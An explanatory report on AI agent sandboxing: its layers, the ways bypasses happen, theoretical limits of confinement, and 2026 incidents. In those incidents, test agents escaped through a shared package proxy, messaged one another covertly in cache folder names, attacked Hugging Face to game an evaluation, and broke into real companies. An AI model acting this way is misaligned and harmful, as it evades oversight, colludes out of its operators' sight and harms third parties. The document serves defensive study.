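# Whether an AI agent sandbox can be free of bypasses, and what a map of documented failure classes can prove

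## What an agent sandbox is and what counts as a bypass

An AI agent is a model that uses tools to take actions such as running commands, editing files and calling network services, usually in a loop that continues until the task is finished. An agent sandbox is the software, hardware and settings that limit what those actions can affect. Coding agents are the most common case, because they need a working computer to be useful and, without a sandbox, would have all the access of the developer who started them. A bypass is a way for the agent to cause an effect that the sandbox's operator forbids. People in computer security were asking whether any sandbox can be free of bypasses before AI agents existed. Vendors and researchers often answer that question with a failure-class map, which is an inventory of the known kinds of failure with a defence or test against each.

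### Why operators sandbox agents

The simplest alternative is to ask a person before each action. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, began that way. The company's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users approved roughly 93% of the permission prompts and paid less attention to each one as they saw more of them. Anthropic then put the agent in a sandbox, which reduced prompts by 84% because the agent no longer had to ask about actions inside the sandbox.

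Sandbox use is uneven. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found in July 2026 that Claude Code's sandbox was opt-in and that OpenCode had only command rules. A third agent, Hermes, had no operating-system isolation of its own in some 642,000 lines of code and relied on six interchangeable backends for containment. In an informal survey by Prasakis (*SideKernel*, 2026), fewer than 40% of the 68 respondents who worked with coding agents ran them in a sandbox.

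Most of the tools that confine agents come from decades of computer security work on confining untrusted programs. An attacker who targets an ordinary application must usually find a bug before running any code, but an agent can run code from the start because that is its job. An ordinary program also has fixed code that a reviewer can read to work out what permissions it needs. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) point out that an agent has no fixed code to review, because it writes many small programs as it works, and that the right permissions change with the task. In their example, a user asks an agent to comment on an issue in a code repository and then to summarise the same issue. The agent needs write access to the comment box only for the first task.

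An agent can also react to a refusal. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026), a series from the security company Pillar, describes models that retry and combine features in ways no fixed rule anticipated. A bypass does not require an attacker, since Anthropic has seen its Claude models leave a sandbox just to complete a task.

A defence that works most of the time becomes more likely to fail as an agent retries. If a check misses a forbidden action with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one miss in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A 1% miss rate gives about a 63% chance over 100 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, so the formula is only a guide, but the risk does rise with more attempts. On a benchmark of prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that the agent reads), Anthropic reports an attack success rate against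 Claude Opus 4.7 of about 0.1% for single attempts and 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts.

### The layers and what each depends on

Most sandboxes combine several mechanisms. **Command rules**, the mechanism closest to the model, accept or refuse a command based on its text. An allowlist permits only the commands it lists, while a denylist permits everything else. A command's text is a poor guide to its effect, because options and configuration can change what a harmless-looking command does. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviews 39 papers, one of which tested 1,709 command denylists from GitHub and found 69.0% to 98.6% of them fragile, depending on the kind of bypass.

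**Process restrictions** rely on the kernel, the core program that controls a computer's files, memory and devices. The kernel checks the operation rather than the command's text, so renaming a command does not avoid the check. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) builds a sandbox from such restrictions on Linux and adds about 5 milliseconds to a program's startup. It uses a command's text only as a signal for tightening other controls, never as a boundary. The design depends on the host's kernel, the supervising process and the software that runs the agent, and the paper leaves kernel vulnerabilities out of scope.

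A **container** gives a group of processes its own view of files, processes and network, but the group still shares the host's kernel, so the container depends on a very large program with a wide interface. Programs make requests to a kernel through system calls. According to *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020), code in a Linux container calls the host kernel directly, so its security rests mainly on restricting these calls, and every restriction risks breaking software. The paper cites a count of 224 different system calls for a typical Ubuntu installation.

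A **userspace kernel** narrows that interface. In gVisor, the best-known example, a program called the Sentry handles the agent's system calls itself and never passes them straight to the host. The Sentry can make only a restricted set of system calls to the host. Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, counted 84 permitted calls in the installation they tested. The sandbox's security then depends on the Sentry and on the part of the host kernel that handles those calls. gVisor relies on the host to protect against hardware attacks and exhaustion of memory or processor time, according to its *Security Model*.

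A **microVM** is a small virtual machine with its own kernel, which a hypervisor separates from the host. An agent that takes over this guest kernel completely still faces that boundary. The boundary depends on the processor, the hypervisor, the host kernel beneath it, and the virtual machine monitor, which supplies the guest's virtual devices. Agache and colleagues put the monitor QEMU at more than 1.4 million lines of code and their own monitor, Firecracker, at about 50,000, with another 120,000 in the part of Linux that both can use.

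The label "microVM" is a weaker guide to a sandbox's exposure than these figures suggest. Andronchik and Lokhmakov checked which of 14 routes used by past exploits were reachable. They found 5 under gVisor, 7 under a product built on Firecracker, and 12 under a different microVM product. A reachable route is not a working exploit, but the two microVM products still differed widely.

The **network filter** controls where data goes, which none of the above does. It is usually a proxy outside the sandbox that passes traffic only to permitted destinations. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains why a sandbox needs both file and network limits: an agent with open network access can send out any file it can read, and an agent with open file access can tamper with files to gain network access. The filter's protection depends on the proxy and on everything the permitted destinations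 allow. After a leak through an approved address, Anthropic now suggests treating each entry on a network allowlist as permission to use every function reachable there.

The last layer keeps **credentials** away from the agent. Docker's *Isolation layers*, which documents a commercial microVM sandbox, describes a proxy on the host that adds the secret key to outgoing requests, so the key never enters the virtual machine. The agent cannot steal the key but can still use it. How much harm it can do then depends on the proxy and on the permissions the owner gave the key.

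### Policy, threat model, trusted base and bypass

A *policy* specifies which effects the sandbox must allow and which it must prevent. A *threat model* is a set of assumptions about what the agent can do, what it may try and which parts are trusted. Prasakis assumes that the agent has full privileges inside the sandbox and that the reason for its hostility does not matter. Andronchik and Lokhmakov assume one operator who runs untrusted code on trusted machines, and exclude attacks between customers of a shared service.

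The *trusted base* is every component that must work correctly for the policy to hold. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists the host operating system, the isolation mechanisms, the policy itself and the component that permits or refuses each action among these components. The model is meant to be outside the trusted base, but in practice systems often rely on it to enforce rules. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that a rule that holds only because of the model's training holds only with some probability.

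A *bypass* is any way for the agent to cause an effect that the policy forbids, whether or not the enforcing software is broken. Because this definition depends on the policy, the same event can be a bypass of one sandbox and permitted behaviour in another.

A developer might run a coding agent in a microVM that shares one project folder with the developer's computer. The agent can read and change everything in that folder. It can reach only one network destination, a package proxy that fetches software packages on its behalf. No credentials enter the virtual machine. Docker sells a similar sandbox that permits more network destinations by default.

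The policy lets the agent do anything inside the microVM, edit the project folder and send requests to the proxy. It forbids the agent from accessing any other file on the host, getting its own code running on the host before the developer has reviewed it, or contacting any other machine. The threat model assumes the agent has administrator rights inside the microVM and can make as many attempts as the session allows. It also assumes an honest developer who keeps using the usual editor and build tools on the folder.

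### Four routes to a forbidden effect

*The enforcing code is faulty.* In the example, an error in the virtual machine monitor might let the agent write to the host's memory. Rashidi confirmed a real case in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, whose entries are called CVEs. A flaw in runc, a widely used program for starting containers, let a crafted container reach the host's files. A patch fixes such a fault, and better code might have avoided it.

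*The settings are wrong.* For example, a developer might mean to share the project folder but share the whole home directory. Every component works as designed, but the policy still fails. Defaults can have the same result. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands unsandboxed if its sandbox cannot start.

*The policy permits too much.* Suppose the package proxy also accepts uploads, and the agent uses one to send the project's source code to a stranger. The policy allowed requests to the proxy, so strictly speaking this was not a bypass. The policy prohibited less than the developer intended. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats this gap as an open research problem, since enforcing a policy does not show that it captures what people intended. The developer can fix the written policy by adding that project contents must not reach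 anyone outside by any route. The same upload is then a bypass, and the fault lies in the proxy's settings. The example used here includes this added prohibition.

*A trusted program outside the sandbox acts on the agent's output.* The agent edits a file in the project folder, which it is allowed to do. The developer's editor later reads the file and runs a command from it on the host. Cohen and colleagues found this pattern behind most of the escapes they reproduced in four coding tools, and Docker warns that build files, editor settings and similar files can execute during normal work. By the definition above, the editor is part of the trusted base, even though nobody chose to include it. So is every other host program that reads the folder, which makes the trusted base in this example much larger than a microVM and a proxy.

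### Three claims about bypasses

The claim that a sandbox is secure can mean any of three things, and different evidence would disprove each. Let *a* be any sequence of actions the agent can take, and let *e* be any set of conditions in which the sandbox might run, including software versions, settings and its users' habits.

**"No bypass is known"** means that, as of a given date, nobody has reported a pair (*a*, *e*) that leads to a forbidden effect. In the example, one published flaw in the installed virtual machine monitor refutes the claim if the agent can use it to reach the host. A zero-day, a vulnerability that the maintainers do not yet know about, does not refute the claim while it stays secret, even if an agent is exploiting it. The claim is therefore stronger the more thoroughly people have searched for bypasses. Andronchik and Lokhmakov examined a microVM engine, libkrun, that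 had no published CVEs, but also no academic study and no upstream fuzzing (automated testing with malformed inputs). They declined to rank its record against those of the other engines.

**"No bypass of class C exists under assumptions A"** means that for every *a* in C and every *e* that satisfies A, no forbidden effect follows. In the example, C is all attempts to change host files outside the project folder through the folder-sharing code. A is the assumption that the processor, host kernel and hypervisor behave as specified and that the developer has shared only that folder. A single request that makes the sharing code write to a host file outside that folder while A holds refutes the claim. An escape through a faulty hypervisor doesn't refute it, because A no longer holds. The editor running the agent's file doesn't refute it either, because that route is outside C.

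If A is false on the developer's machine, the claim remains true but guarantees no protection there. Earendil Works acknowledges such limits for Gondolin, its virtual-machine sandbox. It assumes a trustworthy host, excludes side channels such as timing, and accepts that an escape from the underlying virtual machine software compromises the host.

**"No bypass exists"** drops both limits, so it means that no *a* succeeds under any *e*. Any route to a forbidden effect in the example, including the editor's, refutes it. So would a covert channel, which passes information through something not meant to carry it. For instance, an agent could encode a secret in its choice of packages to request, so that someone observing the requests could read it. Rivet's *Security Model* makes a claim in this form about the product agentOS, stating "There are no host escapes" beneath a warning that the software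 is in beta and still under security review. The text that follows names particular things guest code cannot do, such as starting a process on the host, so the sentence is probably best read as a claim about certain classes that leaves out its assumptions.

Whether sandboxes can work at all is disputed. Cohen and colleagues call a denylist sandbox "always one entry short", expect thousands more escapes, and hold that an agent which writes other systems' future inputs was never sandboxed. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* is more optimistic, arguing that enforcement outside the model can give predictable guarantees and that formal verification should show that a generated policy enforces the intended constraints. Much of the disagreement is about where the sandbox's boundary lies. A proof that the microVM isolates its guest would still hold after nearly every escape in Pillar's series,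 because those escapes went through programs on the host that the proof would not cover. The proof would not protect a developer from those escapes if their editor runs whatever it finds in the project folder.

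## What the theorems on undecidability and hidden channels rule out

The theoretical case against a perfect sandbox rests on two arguments that took shape in the 1970s. The first, from the theory of computation, is that no algorithm can decide, for every program or every system, whether it is secure. The second is that a confined program can leak information through its effect on equipment it shares with others. Both arguments are sound, but they don't prove that sandboxes cannot work.

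### Whether a right can leak

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) models a computer's security as a table called the access matrix. Each row stands for a subject, such as a running program, and each column for an object, such as a file. Subjects also count as objects, so they have columns too. A cell lists the subject's rights over the object, such as the right to read or write to it. A fixed set of commands changes the table. Each command checks that certain cells contain certain rights, then performs a short series of steps that each add or remove a right, or create or destroy a subject or object. For example, one command might let a file's owner give another program the right to read the file.

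The safety question is whether a right can leak. A starting matrix is *unsafe* for a right *r* if some sequence of commands enters *r* into a cell that did not contain it. Any system that allows sharing must let rights spread, so many leaks are harmless. Harrison and colleagues therefore suggest removing trusted subjects from the matrix before asking the question. For a coding agent in a microVM, the operator would remove the developer's row and ask whether the agent can ever gain the right to write to a host file outside the project folder.

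Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm answers this question correctly for every system and every starting matrix. Their proof uses the halting problem. A Turing machine is a minimal model of a computer, in which a head moves along a tape of cells and reads and writes one symbol at a time under fixed rules. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every such machine, whether it ever stops. The 1976 proof builds a protection system that imitates any given Turing machine:

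- Each tape cell becomes a subject, and each subject owns the next one, which puts the cells in order.
- The symbol in a cell becomes a right that its subject has over itself. The subject under the head has one extra right, which records the machine's current state.
- Each of the machine's rules becomes a command that checks for a particular state and symbol, removes them and enters the new ones.
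- When the head moves onto fresh tape, a command creates a new subject.

At most one command can apply at any moment, so the protection system follows the machine step by step. The right that represents the machine's final state enters the matrix only if the machine reaches that state. An algorithm that could always decide whether a right can leak would therefore solve the halting problem, so it cannot exist. The result is stronger when the system imitates a universal Turing machine, which can run any other. There is then one fixed set of commands for which no algorithm can decide, for every starting matrix, whether that right can leak.

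The theorem rules out a method that works in all cases, but it still allows an answer in a particular case. Harrison and colleagues compared it with a known result about grammars. No algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary grammar is ambiguous, yet people can write a grammar for a particular programming language and prove it unambiguous. They wrote that their result "should not dampen the spirits" of people who verify operating systems, because those people only have to consider restricted or individual cases.

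The proof also assumes that new subjects can be created without limit, because the tape may grow forever. A real computer can hold only finitely many subjects, so the question becomes decidable, but answering it may still take too long. Without commands that create subjects or objects, the problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory. Such problems probably take exponential time.

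### Systems for which an algorithm can answer

Restrictions on the commands can make the question much easier. Harrison and colleagues found an algorithm for *mono-operational* systems, in which each command performs a single step. Such a command cannot both create a subject and give it rights, so an attacker gains almost nothing by creating many subjects. The number of commands in the shortest leak is therefore at most about the number of cells times the number of kinds of right. For 3 subjects, 10 objects and 4 kinds of right, an algorithm only has to search sequences of fewer than 200 commands. Tripunitara and Li later found a faulty assumption in the original analysis of how hard this case is, and gave a corrected proof in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*.

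Few real systems meet the restriction. Even the simple Unix scheme that Harrison and colleagues describe does not, because its command for creating a file also makes someone the owner. Some other restrictions do not help. Purdue University's lecture *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model* notes that safety remains undecidable in systems that never delete a right or destroy anything.

In the take-grant model, by contrast, an algorithm can decide security in time proportional to the system's size. Jones, Lipton and Snyder showed this in 1976, according to the textbook chapter *Foundational Results*. The model represents subjects and objects as points joined by arrows labeled with rights, and it fixes the rules in advance. A subject with the *take* right over a point can take any right the point has. A subject with the *grant* right over a point can give it any right the subject has. Two further rules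 let a subject create new points and give up its own rights.

Safety is decidable in the take-grant model even though the model allows unlimited creation and its rules are not mono-operational, so neither feature makes a system undecidable by itself. The model is quick to analyse but inflexible. A subject that can grant anything to another can grant everything it has, and an owner cannot allow some grants and forbid others. Sandbox designers face the same trade-off, since less flexible permissions are easier to analyse.

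### Rice's theorem and the containment argument

The access matrix records who may do what, but it doesn't cover what programs compute. An agent writes code, and an operator might want to check that code before it runs. Rice's theorem, from 1953, limits such checks. It shows that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program has a given property, if that property depends only on behaviour and some programs have it while others lack it. The theorem applies to whether a program sometimes deletes a file, but not to whether it has fewer than 100 lines, because that depends on the program's text.

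*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies this reasoning to a superintelligence, a hypothetical machine far more intelligent than any person. If an algorithm could decide whether any given program will harm people, it could decide this for a program that runs some Turing machine and then does something harmful. That program causes harm only if the Turing machine halts, so the algorithm would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The paper also assumes that a superintelligence can run any program, and concludes that no algorithm can solve the containment problem.

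In the proof, containment means a procedure that predicts whether a program will cause harm, blocks it if so, and otherwise lets it run. A sandbox needs no such prediction, because it lets the program run and withholds the means of causing harm. The proof itself relies on a form of isolation. It requires that running the Turing machine harms nobody, on the grounds that a Turing machine is isolated from the external world. It also requires that the program has a harmful operation available, so it would not apply to an environment without one.

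*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a Cambridge research centre that studies existential risk, objects that Rice's theorem concerns arbitrary programs, while engineers study particular ones. A program that prints one line and stops, for example, is easy to predict. The response adds that developers could build an AI that does not execute arbitrary subroutines. This suggestion helps little with a coding agent, whose job is to run new code.

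In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) model an agent as a language model that repeatedly asks a computer to run a program and then reads the output. One of their example agents runs a harmless program and requests a dangerous one if the first ever finishes. No algorithm can predict for every input whether this agent will make the dangerous request, because such an algorithm would solve the halting problem.

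A finite denylist of programs provably misses some dangerous ones, since every dangerous program has infinitely many variants that behave identically. This gives some formal support to the complaint by Cohen and colleagues that a denylist is always one entry short. An allowlist has a similar weakness if it includes an interpreter (a program that runs other programs), because a dangerous program can then be passed to the interpreter as data.

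Franco and Gershenson conclude that nobody can decide, certify or enforce safety after the fact. The claim about enforcement is too strong for a sandbox, because they count an agent as unsafe as soon as it requests a dangerous program, wherever that program runs. A program that erases every file it can reach would do damage on a developer's laptop but might break no rule in a disposable microVM.

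### Limited time and cautious checkers

Real agents have limited memory and time, so every question about them is decidable in principle, but finding the answer can still be impractical. Franco and Gershenson show that predicting a bounded agent is PSPACE-complete. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers a gatekeeper that reads a program and decides whether it will perform a forbidden action within T steps. A program can run the gatekeeper on its own code and then do the opposite of what the gatekeeper predicted. If the verdict comes early enough for the program to act on it within T steps, the verdict is wrong. A gatekeeper that is always right must therefore run for roughly T steps on some programs. In the worst case, it is no faster than running the program in a sandbox for T steps and blocking the forbidden action if it occurs, which is a reason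 to use a sandbox rather than rely on a code scanner.

A checker can still be useful if it sometimes rejects a safe program. A checker is *sound* if it never accepts an unsafe program, and *complete* if it accepts every safe one. The theorems rule out a checker that always gives an answer and is both sound and complete, so designers usually give up completeness. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) gives the example of a checker that ensures programs eventually finish by accepting only those that finish within 100 steps. Every program it accepts does finish, but it also rejects a program that needs 101 steps.

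A better checker can approve more safe programs, but no sound checker can approve all of them. Pérez-Acle imagines a program that searches for evidence of its own safety that a given checker would accept, and performs the forbidden action if it finds any. A sound checker can never accept such evidence, so the program searches forever and is safe, but the checker cannot approve it. Another program tests even numbers in order, starting at 4, and misbehaves if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Approving that program would require proving Goldbach's conjecture, which is still open.

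These examples are contrived, and Pérez-Acle's simulations on 2.2 million random programs suggest that such cases are rare unless someone constructs them. But an agent that rewrites its code after every refusal does not produce random programs, so the simulations are weak evidence of how often it would run into the gap. If the checker is sound, the gap results in some safe programs being rejected. The agent then has to write them another way, as programmers do when a type-checker rejects their code.

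### What a monitor can enforce

A monitor, such as a kernel or firewall, observes a program as it runs and stops it just before a forbidden step. Hamlen and colleagues give the example of a rule that a program must never write to the boot sector, the part of a disk that starts the computer. No algorithm can decide in advance whether an arbitrary program will obey this rule, but a monitor can enforce it by refusing the write when the program attempts it.

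Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which policies a monitor can enforce. An execution is the sequence of steps in one run of a program. The policy must meet three conditions:

- It judges each execution separately, without comparing it with other runs that the program might have had.
- Once an execution has broken the policy, nothing later can repair it.
- Every violation becomes apparent after a finite number of steps.

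Policies that meet these conditions are *safety properties*, which state that some bad event never happens. One example is "the agent never writes to a host file outside the project folder". "The agent eventually gets network access" is not a safety property, because access might still come no matter how long the agent has waited.

Secrecy fails the first condition. Whether an output reveals a secret depends on what the program would have output if the secret had been different, and a single run cannot show that. In a related result, Pérez-Acle shows that when programs have no time limit, an observer who watches for long enough can confirm any forbidden action that occurs, but no method can confirm every leak. If two runs with different secrets produce different amounts of output, the run with less output may have stopped or may just be slow.

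A monitor can still protect secrets by enforcing a stricter rule. Schneider describes one that forbids a program from sending any message after it has read a file. The rule blocks many harmless messages. It also depends on a complete definition of "sending a message", and Schneider warns that some ways to send one may be buried deep in the system.

Another option is to hide the secret. Hamlen and colleagues consider a file whose existence must stay secret from untrusted programs. A monitor cannot enforce this policy, but a tool that modifies programs before they run can, by making every directory listing omit the file. Programs that would have ignored the file behave as before. Keeping credentials in a proxy outside the sandbox works similarly.

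Schneider's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for a monitor to enforce a policy. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, distinguishes actions a monitor can prevent from actions it can only observe. Schneider's own example is that a monitor cannot stop time, so it cannot guarantee that a program will get a resource within ten seconds. The monitor must also see every relevant step, and the program must be unable to tamper with the monitor. If a developer's editor runs a file that the agent wrote, a monitor that checks only the agent's actions will miss what the editor does on the host.

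### Lampson's confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer can use an untrusted service on private data without letting it pass the data to the service's owner or anyone else. Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three groups. *Storage channels* are places, such as files, where the program can leave data for an outsider to read. *Legitimate channels* are outputs that the program is supposed to produce, such as a bill, in which it can encode extra information. *Covert channels* are side effects of running, such as how much the program slows down the rest of the machine.

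Total isolation would prevent all of these leaks, but the program could then call no other program, including the operating system, which Lampson considered impractical. Even ordinary sharing of a processor can leak information. Alternatively, the customer could decide in advance everything an outsider will be able to observe, such as the running time, and the operating system would hold the program to those values by slowing it down or generating dummy activity.

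Lampson thought that this could work, but someone would first have to list every channel, and he doubted that any rigorous way to do so exists for a system of even moderate complexity. His doubt was an informal judgement that no theorem in the note supports. According to a Purdue University lecture's summary of Steven Lipner's 1975 paper, operators can close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of speed, but closing covert channels seems to carry an unreasonable performance penalty.

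### How much a covert channel can carry

Noise slows a covert channel but does not close it. Lampson pointed out that a suitable code gets the information through reliably as long as the program has some effect on the system, however small. Information theory gives the maximum rate. In a *binary symmetric channel*, the sender transmits one of two signals, and the receiver misreads each with the same probability p, independently of the others. With B signals a second, the capacity in bits a second is

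C = B(1 − H(p)), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

H(p) is the uncertainty that errors leave about each signal. It is 0 if the receiver never makes a mistake and 1 if p is one half, in which case the receiver learns nothing.

Suppose an agent sends 100 signals a second by varying its load on a shared processor, and the receiver misreads 10% of them. H(0.1) is about 0.469, so the capacity is 100 × 0.531, or about 53 bits a second, which is roughly 0.57 megabytes a day. A large project would take a long time to leak at that speed, but a 256-bit encryption key would take about 5 seconds. With 49% errors, the capacity falls to about 0.03 bits a second, and leaking the key would take about two and a half hours. Capacity is an upper limit, so a real transfer would take somewhat longer.

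Lampson suggested limiting the capacity of covert channels as a less demanding alternative to closing them. These figures show that such a limit protects large files much better than it protects keys and passwords.

Shared hardware also creates *side channels*, which leak information without the victim's cooperation. In September 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich described one called VMScape, which let code in a virtual machine read the memory of QEMU, the virtual machine monitor on the host. The branch predictor, the part of a processor that guesses which instructions will come next, did not fully separate the virtual machine from QEMU. The flaw affected AMD's Zen processors and some older Intel ones. On one AMD processor, the researchers read about 32 bytes a second, nearly five times the rate in the example above.

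Channels like these break secrecy policies. If the agent in the microVM example shares a processor with a program an outsider controls, the network filter alone cannot keep the project's contents secret.

A policy against unauthorised writes can hold even when covert channels exist, because sending information through one does not change any protected file. But if the leaked information is a password, someone may use it to log in and change files. Some hardware faults, which are a separate problem from covert channels, can break a write policy directly by letting one program alter another's memory.

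### Which absolute claims fall

The undecidability theorems rule out a scanner that correctly judges every program an agent could write. They also rule out a single tool that can certify every configuration of a system as flexible as the access matrix. If an agent holds a secret and shares hardware with an outsider's program, the claim that nothing can leak is untenable unless the operator has closed every channel between them. The evidence against that claim comes from channels that people have found and measured, since Lampson's note does not prove that such channels are unavoidable.

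None of these results shows that a particular sandbox has a bypass. They are compatible with machine-checked proofs about real systems, which researchers have produced for at least one operating system kernel. A claim of the form "no bypass of class C exists under assumptions A" can therefore be true, and for unauthorised writes the theorems give no special reason to doubt it. For secrecy, the assumptions must address shared hardware, as Gondolin's do by excluding side channels.

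The claim that a sandbox has no bypasses is false if it is made without any assumptions, because a developer can share the wrong folder or a processor can leak memory. These failures have little to do with undecidability.

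## How sandboxes for AI agents have failed in use

The theorems don't settle whether the sandboxes in use have bypasses, and the evidence on that comes from incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute each discovered that agents in their cybersecurity tests had acted against real people or organisations. OpenAI's agents got out through a service they had permission to use. Anthropic's agents had an internet connection that nobody knew about, while the institute had deliberately given its agents one.

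### A package proxy becomes a way out

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must turn a known software vulnerability into a working attack. To measure the most its models could do, the company switched off the filters that normally block such work. Each agent ran in a container with no direct internet access. OpenAI (2026), in its first public account of the incident, called the environment "highly isolated" and said agents could use the network only to install software packages. The agents installed them through Artifactory, a proxy that fetched packages from public registries and kept copies. The developer in the microVM example relies on the same kind of proxy.

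Many agents shared a package proxy that could store files as well as deliver packages, which the sandbox's design had not accounted for. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent in a training run in May 2026 lacked a file it needed and left a note in the proxy's storage asking other agents to upload it. Others found such notes and began leaving their own. This required no vulnerability, because OpenAI had given the agents a shared login. By late May, agents were also exploiting a flaw in the proxy to make it contact the internet for them. In late June, agents working on ExploitGym used another flaw to gain administrator access to the proxy.

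An internal team at OpenAI saw the messages and some of the forbidden internet access around May 26. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym but advised that the run could continue. On July 4 the agents' traffic made the proxy unavailable, and staff investigating the outage found signs of a takeover. They rebuilt the proxy, removed the shared login from new workloads and blocked the vulnerable routes they knew of. Less than two days after the rebuilt proxy came online, agents reached the internet through it again by exploiting a separate flaw, a zero-day.

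METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the days that followed in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The report describes how agents OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another made contact. The proxy's cache showed each agent what others had fetched, because its makers had not designed it to keep users' activity separate. One agent began leaving messages in the names of folders it created there, which required only the permissions needed to install packages. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours. By July 13, roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had taken part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. These figures are estimates. METR's investigators relied heavily on AI tools they describe as often unreliable,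 and their data omit a small part of the activity.

In Lampson's terms, the cache was a storage channel, and OpenAI's repairs had not closed it. The channel also changed the odds of an escape. The formula for repeated attempts holds only if the attempts are independent, but these agents shared their discoveries, so one agent's success could give hundreds of others the same access.

Many of the agents had tasks they could not complete as intended. Of the benchmark's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model in OpenAI's tests. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Accounts of the agents' motive differ slightly. Hugging Face's timeline, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, describes the intrusion as an attempt to cheat the evaluation. METR found that the agents seemed to want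 information about how the automated scorer worked more than they wanted the answers.

### What the agents reached at Hugging Face

Once online, the agents collected Hugging Face credentials already exposed on the internet and uploaded malicious datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that flaws in the company's data-processing software let a dataset run code on its machines. This failure is much like that of an editor running a file written by an agent, except that the trusted program belonged to another company.

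The agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets. They gained administrator-level access to one cluster of servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a single worker to administrative access across several clusters in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face found unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials, but no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site.

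Hugging Face noticed the attack first, when its monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, flagged the intrusion. The company disclosed it on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on July 20, twelve days after the escape. An alert about a later attack, on OpenAI's own systems, had led its staff to a store of Hugging Face credentials, and Hugging Face confirmed it had already replaced two of them. OpenAI now monitors its agents' written reasoning more widely, and it believes the current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

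Hugging Face closed the vulnerable code paths, rebuilt the affected machines and made sure serious alerts would reach someone within minutes, any day of the week. OpenAI removed the proxy from the research environment, required microVMs there and at first blocked all outbound network access.

On July 9, two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox. OpenAI's network controls blocked the second agent's attempt to reach the internet, and it got out only by exploiting the proxy. MicroVMs alone would not have prevented the escape, since the agents could have contacted the same proxy from inside a microVM. This route would not have existed if OpenAI had installed the necessary packages in advance and given the agents no network access.

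### How permitted services extend an agent's reach

The network controls were not enough because they governed only the connections leaving the sandbox. An agent can also reach other systems indirectly, through any chain of programs or machines in which each can send data to the next or make it do something. In OpenAI's environment, the agents were allowed to connect to the proxy, and the proxy needed internet access to do its job. The filter could correctly block every direct connection to the internet while the agents reached the internet through the proxy.

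Arrows can also lead back towards the operator. OpenAI's agents replaced a trusted software image in the proxy's cache with one of their own. Any machine that later fetched the trusted image could have run the agents' code, although OpenAI found no evidence that any did. Services can add arrows even when they have no flaws. After reaching the internet, some agents relayed data through public web tools, including a screenshot service.

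An operator can map the connections that exist by design, but not those created by undiscovered flaws. A careful operator therefore has to assume that the agent may take over any service it can contact, and then ask what that service can reach. OpenAI's new design likewise assumes that an agent may compromise any single service or machine, and it blocks high-risk workloads from reaching the internet either directly or through intermediaries.

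Operators can limit an agent's reach without removing its access to packages. A fixed collection of packages can be served without an internet connection. Giving each agent a separate read-only copy would also eliminate the shared message board. If the proxy must fetch new packages, a firewall outside it can restrict it to known registries, so that an agent that takes over the proxy doesn't gain access to the whole internet. This still leaves some risk, because strangers can publish packages on a public registry, and agents may be able to as well.

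### A test network that was open by mistake

An agent did that in one of Anthropic's tests. OpenAI's disclosure had prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have had internet access, and *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review. In the tests at issue, an agent had to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to its prompt, the agent was in a simulation with no internet access. But the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment.

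The review found six runs in which agents had broken into the systems of three organisations, mostly with basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords:

- In four runs, agents attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. They obtained credentials and access to a database containing several hundred rows of production data.
- In another run, an agent published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the agent used that company's credentials to get further into its systems.
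- In the remaining run, an agent scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

None of these agents had to defeat any part of the sandbox. Their internet access was still a bypass, because the policy forbade it.

Nobody noticed the activity at the time, and neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had detected it. Anthropic's first search also missed a set of transcripts that included a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic disclosed this incident in a later assessment, after scanning about 481 million transcripts and finding no other case as serious. From January until the review in July, it would have been true to say that no bypass of these test environments was known.

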